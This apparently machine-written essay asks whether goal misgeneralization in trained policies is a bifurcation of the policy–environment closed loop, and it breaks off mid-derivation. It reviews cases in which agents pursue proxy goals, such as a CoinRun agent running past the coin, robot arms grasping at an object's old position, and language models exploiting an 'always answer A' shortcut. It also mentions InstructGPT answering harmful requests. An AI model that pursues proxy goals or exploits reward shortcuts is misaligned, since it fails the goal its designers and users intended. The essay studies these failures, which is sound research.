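# Goal misgeneralization as bifurcation: do policies change behaviour abruptly under distribution shift because their closed loop changes?

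## Policies, closed loops and bifurcations: the background

In reinforcement learning, engineers let a program try actions, score the results with a number called the reward, and adjust the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. This produces a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to what it does next, without anyone having to specify what to do in each situation. Such policies steer robots and play video games, often very well. But in surroundings unlike those of its training, a policy sometimes keeps its skill and uses it to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

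Bifurcation theory, a much older subject, is the branch of mathematics that studies changes in kind in dynamical systems (systems whose present state determines what comes next). For example, moving a trailer's load back by a centimetre makes hardly any difference at first, but once the load is too far back, another centimetre makes the trailer snake behind the car. Goal misgeneralization may sometimes be a change of this sort, in which the environment drifts gradually with no visible effect until the policy and its environment together settle into different behaviour. Researchers have studied trained policies as dynamical systems, but nobody appears to have published the whole claim, so it has to be judged on evidence gathered for other purposes.

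### A policy in its environment

A shower controller trained by reinforcement learning can serve as an example. It operates a motorised mixing valve, and its environment is everything it acts on: the valve, pipes, boiler and water. Every few seconds, the controller reads the temperature and turns the valve, which changes the temperature. During training, it also receives a reward, which is higher the closer the water is to 38 °C. One shower, from tap on to tap off, is an episode. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same cycle in general terms; training aims to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

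According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". It defines the goal that the designers asked for, but the trained policy may not serve that goal everywhere, because it may score well for reasons that hold only in its training environment.

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a policy meets in training and those it meets in deployment. Suppose the shower controller learned in houses with weak boilers and is then installed in a house where the same turn of the valve changes the temperature several times as much. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such cases as a family of environments, each labelled by a "context" that stays fixed within an episode and can differ between episodes. Training uses some contexts and testing uses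 others. In the survey's example of a self-driving car, the context includes the location, the weather, the time of day and the road surface. When a single number describes how far the new environment is from the old one, we call it the shift parameter, μ. In the shower, μ is the change in temperature per unit turn of the valve, and the training houses have μ = 1.

### The closed loop

Engineers often freeze a policy when they deploy it. The one that beat champion players of the racing simulator Gran Turismo ran as a fixed controller with no further learning, as Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*. With the policy π fixed, the action at each step follows from the state, and the whole arrangement reduces to one equation:

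s(k+1) = T(s(k), π(s(k)); μ)

Here s(k) is the state at step k, π(s(k)) is the action the policy takes there, and T is the environment's rule for producing the next state. The loop is "closed" because each step starts from the result of the last. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, write this equation for trained policies, without μ. Adding μ is standard in bifurcation theory, which studies a family of systems at once.

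The form covers a policy that observes only part of the state, because its action is still a function of the state. It also covers a policy with memory if the memory is counted as part of the state. When μ affects the policy's input, as with fog on a camera, the next state still depends only on s(k) and μ. Randomness is harder to accommodate because the next state then has a probability distribution, and claims about where the loop settles become claims about likelihoods.

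In the shower example, let s be the number of degrees above 38, and suppose that training produced the rule π(s) = −0.5s, so the controller turns the valve toward cold by half the excess. If the environment's rule is T(s, a; μ) = s + μa, the closed loop is s(k+1) = (1 − 0.5μ)s(k). In a training house, where μ = 1, water that starts 8 degrees too hot is 4 degrees too hot at the next step, then 2, then 1. With the same controller in a house where μ = 3, the sequence is 8, −4, 2, −1, so the water alternates between too hot and too cold for a few seconds before it settles. With the same controller and μ = 5, the sequence is 8, −12, 18, and the swings grow until they reach the limits of the hot and cold supply. The water then keeps alternating between scalding and freezing.

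Examining the policy alone would not have distinguished these outcomes. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, encountered this problem without any change of environment. They trained neural networks to imitate an optimal controller for a simulated system resembling a fluid flow, and measured test accuracy by how close each network's output came to the optimal output on states held back from training. A "surprisingly large fraction" of the networks failed to stabilise the system despite good accuracy. One followed the optimal path until about time 15 and then became unstable. Test accuracy treats each state separately, but in the closed loop each error changes the next state, where the network errs again, and the errors may cancel or accumulate. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was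 Learned has Changed*, adds that deployment is itself a source of distribution shift, because a network's own actions alter which states it encounters.

### Where the loop settles

A fixed point is a state that the loop maps to itself, s* = T(s*, π(s*); μ). In the shower, it is s* = 0, which is water at 38 degrees. A limit cycle is a set of states that the loop goes through repeatedly, as when the water alternates between scalding and freezing. A fixed point or cycle is an attractor if the loop converges to it from every state close enough to it. *Dynamical Systems and Their Bifurcations* (Dercole and Rinaldi, 2011) also describes more complicated attractors, including chaotic ones, but fixed points and cycles are enough to begin with.

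The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it. If a system has two attractors, a basin boundary separates their basins, and a start on the boundary leads to neither. For example, a ball balanced on the ridge between two valleys stays there if undisturbed, so the ridge top is a fixed point, but the slightest push makes it roll away and not return.

Nasir and Zenati estimated attractors for trained policies. For a policy that swings a pendulum upright and holds it there, they found a single attractor, at the upright position. For a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, they found an attractor at the landing pad and two strong unintended ones, which drew many trajectories into loops away from the pad. They located attractors by counting where simulated runs had ended after a limited number of steps, and for the lander they examined only a two-dimensional slice of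 an eight-dimensional state. The attractors are therefore estimates, but the contrast between the two policies is stark.

### Testing stability by linearization

Linearization is the standard way to tell whether a fixed point is an attractor without trying every start around it. It approximates the rule near the fixed point by keeping only the part proportional to the small distance δ from that point. With one state variable this gives δ(k+1) = mδ(k), where the multiplier m is the slope of the closed loop at the fixed point. After n steps an initial distance δ becomes mⁿδ, which shrinks to zero if m lies between −1 and 1. With several variables, a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian replaces m, and the multipliers are its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches certain special directions). If they are complex, the state spirals. The fixed point is stable if all multipliers lie inside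 the unit circle of the complex plane, and unstable if at least one lies outside.

Many textbook systems run in continuous time, dx/dt = f(x). A small distance from a fixed point then changes as e^(λt), and the fixed point is stable if all eigenvalues λ have negative real part. This agrees with the discrete-time test, because sampling a continuous system once per unit of time gives multipliers e^λ, which lie inside the unit circle exactly when the real part of λ is negative.

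For a policy in an environment, the slope has a telling structure, which Lippi writes out:

m = ∂T/∂s + (∂T/∂a)(∂π/∂s)

The policy enters m only through its slope, which the environment multiplies by its response to actions. In the shower, m = 1 − 0.5μ. At μ = 4, m reaches −1 and the comfortable temperature stops being an attractor, although π has not changed. Lippi's analysis also shows that a small constant error in the policy's output moves the resting state by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − m). This factor is 2 when m = 0.5, 10 when m = 0.9 and 100 when m = 0.99, so an error that is too small to notice in one environment can be obvious in another.

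Linearization describes the dynamics only near the fixed point, so it can't determine how large the basin of attraction is. It also can't determine whether the fixed point is stable when a multiplier lies exactly on the unit circle and none lies outside. Many bifurcations happen in these cases.

### Bifurcations and three standard equations

In the lecture notes *Bifurcations*, Bertram defines a bifurcation as "a qualitative change in the asymptotic structure of a dynamical system". In practice this means a change in the number, type or stability of attractors as a parameter crosses a critical value. Dercole and Rinaldi use a somewhat wider definition. They divide the possible parameter values into regions within which the trajectories of one system can be smoothly deformed into those of another. They call every point on a border between regions a bifurcation point, including some where only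 the arrangement of unstable states changes. A system inside a region is structurally stable, which means that small enough changes in its parameters do not qualitatively change its trajectories.

Mathematicians study each type of bifurcation through its normal form, the simplest equation in which it occurs, scaled so that the change happens at μ = 0.

The saddle-node bifurcation has the normal form dx/dt = μ − x². Moehlis (2001), in the tutorial *Bifurcations*, finds its fixed points by setting the right-hand side to zero. For positive μ there are two, x = √μ and x = −√μ. The slope of the right-hand side is −2x, so the upper point is stable and the lower one is unstable. The lower point bounds the stable point's basin of attraction. When μ = 1, the system rests at 1 and recovers from any push that leaves it above −1, but when μ = 0.01, it rests at 0.1 and recovers only if the push leaves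 it above −0.1. At μ = 0 the two points merge, and for negative μ there are no fixed points.

As μ decreases slowly, the resting state drifts, gently at first, and then the system leaves. Where it goes depends on the full system's other attractors, which the normal form does not describe. The departure can start slowly. With μ = −0.01 and a start at x = 0.5, the state has only reached about −0.07 after 20 units of time, but it diverges before 30. An observer who stopped at 20 might well report a resting state near zero.

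In the pitchfork bifurcation, dx/dt = μx − x³, the right-hand side factors into x(μ − x²), so x = 0 is always a fixed point, and for positive μ there are two more at x = ±√μ. The slope of the right-hand side is μ − 3x². At zero it equals μ, so zero is stable while μ is negative and unstable once μ is positive. At the two outer points it equals −2μ, so they are stable whenever they exist. As μ rises past zero, the system stops returning to the middle and settles on one side, and a tiny push determines which. The outer states move away from zero gradually, lying at ±0.1 when μ = 0.01 and at ±0.5 when μ = 0.25. This behaviour requires perfect symmetry between the two sides. Adding a constant bias to the right-hand side breaks that symmetry and gives the cusp model.

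In a Hopf bifurcation a steady state gives way to a cycle. This needs two state variables. One version is dr/dt = μr − r³ and dθ/dt = ω, where r is the distance from the fixed point and θ is the angle around it. The equation for r is the pitchfork equation restricted to r ≥ 0. The eigenvalues at the fixed point are μ ± iω, so their real part changes from negative to positive at μ = 0. When μ is negative, the state spirals in to rest. When μ is positive, it ends up circling at distance √μ. As μ rises past 0, a robot that had stood still would begin to sway, slightly at first and then more widely. Discrete-time loops have an analogous bifurcation, in which a complex pair of multipliers crosses the unit circle. They also have one with no counterpart in the three equations above, in which a multiplier passes through −1 and the state begins to alternate, as in the shower at μ = 4.

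Not every bifurcation is abrupt, which matters for the conjecture about policies. Dercole and Rinaldi call a bifurcation catastrophic when a microscopic change of the parameter sends every state near the old attractor to a macroscopically different one. The saddle-node is catastrophic, but the pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations in the versions above are not, because the new behaviour grows out of the old. Both become catastrophic if the sign of the cubic term is reversed. For example, in dx/dt = μx + x³ with μ negative, the basin of the resting state at zero extends only to ±√(−μ). The basin shrinks to nothing as μ rises to zero, and beyond that there is no attractor nearby.

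Their example from ecology shows how a catastrophic change looks to an observer. A farmer adds one cow to a pasture every year. The grass thins smoothly until the herd passes a threshold, and then the grass collapses to zero. To bring it back, the farmer has to cut the herd to well below that threshold, not just remove the last cow added.

### What the theory assumes

Bifurcation theory requires a parameter that can vary continuously. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) gives gravity and friction as examples of contexts, and both can vary this way. Many benchmarks have no such parameter. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels that Kirk and colleagues discuss, the context is the seed of a random number generator, so level 17 is no closer to level 18 than to level 9,000. To study bifurcations there,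 a researcher must first choose a feature of the levels that varies continuously, such as a distance. The rule should also be smooth, because linearization requires a derivative, but a policy that picks one of a few buttons switches abruptly between them.

The equations must not otherwise change with time. A frozen policy in an environment with fixed μ meets this condition, but a policy that is still learning does not, because its weights change while the state changes. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to standard bifurcation analysis, which looks for attractors at fixed parameter values. If learning is much slower than the loop, the weights can be treated as nearly constant while the physical state settles, as Lippi does, which in effect makes them slow parameters.

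Finally, attractors describe long-run behaviour, but a short episode may end before the loop settles. In the example of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot's episode ends when the robot reaches its goal or falls. An episode of 20 time units would have ended before the saddle-node example above showed any sign of leaving, and a loop with two attractors may spend an entire episode on its way to one of them. Long-run behaviour is a more natural subject for tasks that continue indefinitely, such as traffic control and the cooling of data centres.

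## Documented cases of goal misgeneralization

Most known cases come from small video games, simulated robot arms and language models, where researchers can change the environment and watch what the policy does. Langosco, Koch and colleagues published the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In the best known, an agent learned a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end.

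### The definition

A low score in a new environment doesn't show that a policy has the wrong goal. A policy that walks into a wall and stays there also scores badly. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Either τ comes from an agent that pursues some reward function R, or it comes from a "device", a rule d for choosing actions that nobody has optimized for anything. Many rewards and many rules are possible, so they average over them:

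p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that the rule d would produce it. The weights η_agt and η_dev are how plausible each reward or rule was before seeing τ. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories. The same quantities give an estimate of the goal the policy pursues, because the weight of R after seeing τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

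Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 gridworld, where an agent moves one square at a time. Every accessible square was a candidate goal. The candidate devices could observe only whether the square directly in front of them was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. If an agent and a device are equally likely beforehand, the probability that τ came from an agent is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)). This probability was 0.9999 for a policy that walked straight to the square where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for a policy that could follow only one route and moved at random when it started off that route.

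The researchers scripted these trajectories, so the check shows only that the definition classifies clear cases correctly. In large environments the sums are intractable, and the result depends on the choice of η. For their video games, Langosco and colleagues instead watched the agent and proposed a proxy goal that would explain its behaviour.

The definition of goal misgeneralization does not require behaviour to change. In the gridworld, the policy that succeeded before still walks to the same square, but the goal has moved. If the shift parameter μ affects neither the policy's actions nor the environment's response to them, the closed loop and its attractors are the same at every μ. The reward still depends on μ, so the score can collapse without a bifurcation. For each case, it therefore matters whether the policy started doing something different or kept doing the same thing for less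 reward.

### Two other kinds of failure

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can fail in two ways. The agent earned reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert partner that already did so, which it learned to follow. It got stuck when its view was turned upside down, which is a capability failure. When it was given a new partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed just as skilfully and collected penalties, which is goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes this distinction in its definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires the agent to be capable in the new situations as well as in training.

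Goal misgeneralization also differs from a misspecified reward, where the designers reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that learned from people's feedback on their answers and became better at convincing those people but not at answering correctly. Such systems score well on the reward they received. Langosco and colleagues point out that in goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct but the policy scores badly on it.

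### Rewards that moved

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. When they made the end wall passable, the agent kept going, so "move right" describes its proxy goal better than "go to the wall".

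The natural shift parameter is the coin's distance from the end of the level, which can vary almost continuously. The agent's behaviour seems to depend on it very little. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than they estimated it would if it ignored the coin, so the coin may have had some influence. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found hardly any influence. They let a CoinRun agent call on a competent player whenever it was unsure what to do. It called mostly at the right-hand wall, after missing the coin, and rarely when it encountered the coin on the way.

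Trinh and colleagues then trained two programs to decide when the agent should get help. The first took the screen as input and triggered help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second took only the agent's internal features as input and triggered help less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). Those features apparently contain no information about the coin. If so, the closed loop is the same wherever the coin is, except that an episode ends early if the agent happens to touch it.

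Langosco and colleagues got the same result with a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner.

For a neural network, the claim that the goal doesn't influence behaviour rests on indirect tests like these. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy in the form of a decision tree, which a person can read directly. The policy was trained in DistShift, a gridworld with the goal always in the top right corner and lava always in the same place. The tree solved the training task consistently, but it had essentially learned to follow the wall, by keeping an empty space on its left, and not to step into lava. That rule doesn't use the goal's position, so moving the goal cannot change the agent's path, although moving the lava can.

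### Choices that never arose in training

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, then tested it in mazes that had a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent couldn't carry on as before, as an agent can when a reward only moves, because its goal object was gone and each replacement matched it only partly. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting mazes in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, this is goal misgeneralization, with colour as the proxy.

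Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) partly revised that reading in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and traced much of the preference to the way computers encode colour. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on green gets no signal from a red line and can detect only the gem. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line and others still went for the gem, although the agents differed only in the random seed of their training. An agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line, so colour channels explain much of the preference but not all of it.

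In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, or two such objects one after the other, and then offered them 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour did. Training did not determine these choices, but they were largely predictable. A single score for each object was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. An agent's proxy goal can depend on its training history and even on its random seed, so an experimenter who looks only at the final training task may well guess it wrong.

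These mazes would suit a graded experiment. One could lower the green value of a line from 255 to 0 in small steps, turning it from yellow to red, and record how often the agent chooses it over the gem at each step. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used only pure colours, with each channel fully on or off, so their data cover yellow and red but not the shades between them.

### Useful steps that became goals

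A proxy goal can also be something the agent needed during training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

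Collecting keys is old behaviour that has become wasteful. The runs that end at the inventory display are more interesting here because they may show a change in where the closed loop settles. Spare keys would rarely have piled up while chests were plentiful, so the agent may have acquired a new place to get stuck. Langosco and colleagues mention these runs only in passing, and judging them would require knowing how their frequency depends on the number of keys per chest.

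Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples on a board with monsters and shields it could pick up for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so shields were nearly always useful. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

They also gave the language model Gopher worked examples of arithmetic in which it first had to ask for the values of two unknown variables. When given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it still asked a question, such as what 6 was. Both systems kept behaving as they had before the shift. The shift parameter is the number of monsters left in one case and the number of unknowns in the other, and neither can vary continuously.

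Shah and colleagues regard another language model, InstructGPT, as only a possible case of goal misgeneralization. It was trained with human feedback to follow instructions, but it also gave informative answers to harmful requests. If the human raters rewarded such answers, the fault lies in the reward and this is not goal misgeneralization.

Some failures of image classifiers also fit the description of goal misgeneralization. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite a classifier that labelled skin lesions malignant when the photograph included a ruler. But a classifier's output doesn't affect the next photograph, so there is no closed loop that could bifurcate.

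### Robot arms that return to the old place

The best evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They learn largely by imitating demonstrations, so "reward" in the definition has to mean success at the task. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket.

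*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the target object by graded amounts, which gives a continuous shift parameter. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell as the displacement grew, and were zero beyond about 0.2 units. A stronger model, π0.5, kept succeeding until about 0.4. The arms tended to move to where the object had been in training. Even with the object removed, an arm still went there and grasped at the air.

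A sharp drop in success can occur with no change in behaviour, even though it may look like a bifurcation. Suppose an arm always closes its gripper at the same point. It succeeds only while the object is between the fingers, so its success rate falls from 100% to zero over a short distance while the arm's motion stays the same. Another arm might follow the object up to a certain displacement and then go back to closing at the original point. Its success rate could trace the same curve, but where its closed loop settles would have changed. Distinguishing the two cases requires plotting where the gripper closes against how far the object has moved.

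Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the positions of the target and another object and recorded where the gripper first closed. They tested one large displacement, not a graded series. Five of the six models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the target's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but it reached the moved target in 42 of 200 episodes.

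They then examined why π0.5 was different. The instruction can influence the arm directly or through the image, where the object's name is linked to its current position. By a stricter criterion, the arm reached the target 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in their original places, the arm reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes even without the direct route. So π0.5 appears to contain both the intended goal and the proxy goal, which require the same movement during training but different movements after the swap. Strengthening one influence and weakening the other, without retraining, raised the rate of reaching moved targets from 22.0% to 52.6% on a larger set of trials. If a graded shift can switch a policy from one goal to another, a policy with two competing goals is a good candidate for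 testing this.

Other experiments changed the instruction rather than the objects. In *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), models that had learned to pick up the alphabet soup in one scene were told to pick up the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the arms tended to carry out the old task. Zhang and colleagues found the same behaviour in three of their six models. The other three, including π0.5, mostly went to where the newly named object had stood in training, so the instruction changed their behaviour but still didn't lead them to the object.

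Some failures of this kind may not involve a wrong goal. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, An, He and colleagues (2026) kept the target and the instruction fixed and moved an irrelevant object around the workspace. Failures clustered in particular regions, and overall failure rates ranged from 0.15 to 0.58. The object's position varies continuously, but they recorded only success or failure, so the arms may have pursued something else in those regions or just fumbled.

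### Language models that choose by position or label

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn rewards either by solving the problems or by choosing A. They then tested the models with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right. When trained on shuffled options instead, the same model chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not rely on the shortcut.

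Some of the affected models could still do the maths. A second language model judged that, on about 66% of problems, Qwen2.5-3B's written reasoning led to the correct answer but the model then chose a wrong option, usually A. The figure was about 19% under a stricter check that looked for the correct number in the reasoning. For the same model trained on shuffled options, the two figures were far lower, at 6% and zero.

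One possible shift parameter is p, the share of test questions whose correct answer is not A. It can vary continuously, but it describes a whole test, not a single episode. A model that always chooses A scores 1 − p, so its score falls linearly as p rises even though its behaviour never changes.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model whose behaviour does change. They taught a small language model to imitate two characters in equal proportion. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then made the model respond as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. The pattern was the same in a variant where the unhelpful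 character, instead of refusing, gives the letter after the correct one, which requires knowing the correct answer. The switch is abrupt because the researchers built it in, and there is nothing between the two labels where one could look for a threshold.

### The cases compared

Few of these experiments varied the shift in steps, so most of the parameters below are ones an experimenter could vary. The last column is a judgement based on the published descriptions.

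| Case | Possible shift parameter | Can it vary continuously? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Distance of the coin from the end of the level | Almost | Score |
| Cheese in a maze | Distance of the cheese from the corner | In whole squares | Score |
| DistShift decision tree | Distance of the goal from its corner | In whole squares | Score, if the lava stays put |
| Yellow gem or red line | Green value of the line's colour | Almost | Unclear, because the choice is new |
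| Pairs of objects in a maze | Colour or shape of an object | Colour almost; shape only with intermediate shapes | Unclear, because the choice is new |
| Keys and chests | Keys per chest | Only roughly, with many objects | Mostly score; occasionally the agent got stuck in a new place |
| Following a partner | Share of the partner's visits in the right order | Only roughly, over many visits | Score |
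| Shields and monsters | Number of monsters left | No | Score |
| Arithmetic with unknowns | Number of unknowns | No | Score |
| InstructGPT (possible case) | Harmfulness of the request | No agreed scale | Unclear |
| Skin-lesion classifier | Visibility of the ruler | Yes | Score; no closed loop |
| Robot arm, object moved | Distance moved | Yes | Mostly score; π0.5 sometimes followed the object |
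| Robot arm, new instruction | Which object the instruction names | No | Score in three models; destination in the other three |
| Correct answer always A | Share of questions whose answer is not A | Yes, across a test | Score |
| Alice and Bob | Label on the question | No | Behaviour, by design |

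## What would make a behavioural change a bifurcation

In most of the documented cases the score changed and the behaviour didn't, which is awkward for the idea that goal misgeneralization is a bifurcation. Written out as an argument, the idea has four steps:

1. A frozen policy and its environment form one dynamical system.
2. Distribution shift changes a parameter of that system.
3. A policy that pursues a goal is taking the system to an attractor.
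4. So if the policy abruptly starts pursuing a different goal, the attractors have changed.

Researchers were applying dynamical systems theory to agents and their environments before deep reinforcement learning. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, modelled an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems that are jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour, and used this framework to design and then analyse a walking controller for a legged agent. Warren (2006), in *The dynamics of perception and action*, applied a similar framework to people bouncing a ball on a racquet, braking a vehicle or finding their way on foot. In his account, attractors correspond to stable solutions of the task, repellers to states the person avoids, and bifurcations to transitions between behaviours. Jaeger and Christaller (1997) designed robot controllers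 in which every switch between modes of behaviour is a bifurcation.

Warren studied people, and Jaeger and Christaller chose their bifurcations by hand. Whether the same description fits a trained policy in an unfamiliar environment depends on each of the four steps.

### One system, and what counts as its parameter

Under the closed-loop equation, a frozen policy and its environment form one system, which can behave in ways the controller can't alone. For example, a smooth system in continuous time needs at least three variables to be chaotic. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth, 2013) uses this fact to show that a simulated agent's neural network can become chaotic through interaction even when it has too few variables to be chaotic in isolation.

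Closed loops of this kind can bifurcate. Pak, Le Thien and Agostino (2025), in *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System*, studied a model of a child on a swing, who pumps by moving their weight in and out in response to their own motion. The model has five variables and a parameter, A, that sets how strongly sensed motion is coupled to neural force. When A is low, the swing comes to rest. As A increases, the resting state loses its stability in a Hopf bifurcation and regular swinging begins. At still higher values, the motion takes twice as many swings to repeat, then four times as many, and so on until it is chaotic. The first doubling coincides with the appearance of a second cycle, in which the swing goes over the top. A describes the child, so changing it isn't distribution shift, but the same equations also have parameters for gravity and friction, which belong to the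 environment.

Distribution shift doesn't always change a parameter, though. Froese and colleagues distinguish an external parameter, which affects a system without being affected by it, from an internal variable, which affects the system and is also affected by it. The coin's position in CoinRun is a parameter because the agent can't move the coin. But in the game with apples, shields and monsters, a monster disappears when it hits an agent that has a shield, so the number of monsters is a variable of the closed loop.

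According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters once they were past the 25 steps of a training episode. In the 200-step test, the agent therefore reached a later part of the same trajectory, under the same rules. It kept collecting shields it no longer needed, although no parameter had crossed a critical value. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen boards without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

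### Goals and attractors

Some goals, such as holding a pendulum upright, correspond to a fixed point. Others, like following a partner around a map, never bring the agent to rest, so their attractors would have to be cycles or something more complicated. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which neighbouring trajectories separate, to estimate how much chaos trained policies produce in continuous control tasks. A goal can therefore correspond to a region where the state keeps moving without ever repeating.

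The converse, that every attractor is a goal, is more clearly false. The place where Shah and colleagues' agent got stuck when its view was upside down is probably an attractor, but nobody would call it the agent's goal. The argument must therefore require, as the definition of goal misgeneralization does, that the agent behaves competently on its way to the attractor.

An agent can also change its goal repeatedly without any change in the attractors. Agmon (2014), in *Action Switching in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, evolved a simulated agent that needed two nutrients, each from a separate food source. When he held the first nutrient near empty and the second at full, the agent went to the first source and stayed there. With the levels reversed, it stayed at the second. In normal operation the levels rise when the agent eats and fall otherwise, so it moves back and forth between the sources.

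If the nutrient levels are fixed parameters, the agent settles in different places at different levels, and there may be a bifurcation between those levels. If they are variables, as they are in normal operation, the agent's visits to both places can belong to one long cycle. Agmon leaves open whether a bifurcation or a moving equilibrium causes the switching. For the argument to work, we have to compare closed loops with different fixed values of μ, rather than two moments in one episode.

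It also matters where one looks for attractors, because looking only inside a policy's network can miss a bifurcation in the closed loop. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, evolved an agent with two interneurons to do two unrelated tasks: catching falling circles while avoiding falling lines, and balancing a pole. It scored 95.8% on the first and 95.4% on the second, with no signal indicating which task it faced. They then held the sensory input fixed at many values taken from both tasks. Each time, the network had exactly one attractor, a fixed point, so the network itself never bifurcated. In one phase, the network's activity was identical in the two tasks even though the agent was behaving in visibly different ways. The difference came from the agent's earlier interaction with the environment.

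### Changes that resemble bifurcations

Even a real and lasting change of goal can have causes other than a bifurcation, such as basin crossing. In the pitchfork equation with μ = 1, starting states of 0.1 and −0.1 lead to the attractors at 1 and −1 respectively. If a new environment only shifts the agent's starting state slightly, every episode may end differently although the equation is the same. Noise, or a parameter that changes too quickly, can also carry a state across the boundary between basins. To rule out basin crossing, an experimenter can run the closed loop from the same wide set of starting states at the values of μ before and after the shift, and check whether an attractor has appeared or disappeared.

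Sometimes the parameter jumps and has no intermediate values, as with the questions labelled A or B that made a language model switch between two characters. If the closed loop is qualitatively different at the two settings, every continuous path between them must still pass through a bifurcation, because a path made up entirely of structurally stable systems keeps the same qualitative behaviour throughout. But the location and type of the bifurcation depend on the path. There are countless ways to blend the numerical representations of the two labels, and each might have its own threshold. Knowing that a bifurcation separates the two behaviours is therefore hardly any use to someone who wants to know how much change is safe.

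A steep but smooth change in choice probabilities is easier to mistake for a bifurcation. Suppose that a policy chooses between two objects at random at the start of each episode, and that it chooses the second with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(μ − μ₀)))

If β = 50, this probability rises from 10% to 90% while μ increases by only 0.09. An experiment that varied μ in steps of 0.2 would show a jump, but smaller steps would show a continuous rise with no critical value, and both outcomes would occur throughout the transition.

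The remaining possibility is that the score collapses while the behaviour stays the same. It deserves more space, because it describes the best-known case.

### The attractor that stays where it was

Reduced to its essentials, the CoinRun agent moves right at some speed v until it reaches the wall at position L:

x(k+1) = min(x(k) + v, L)

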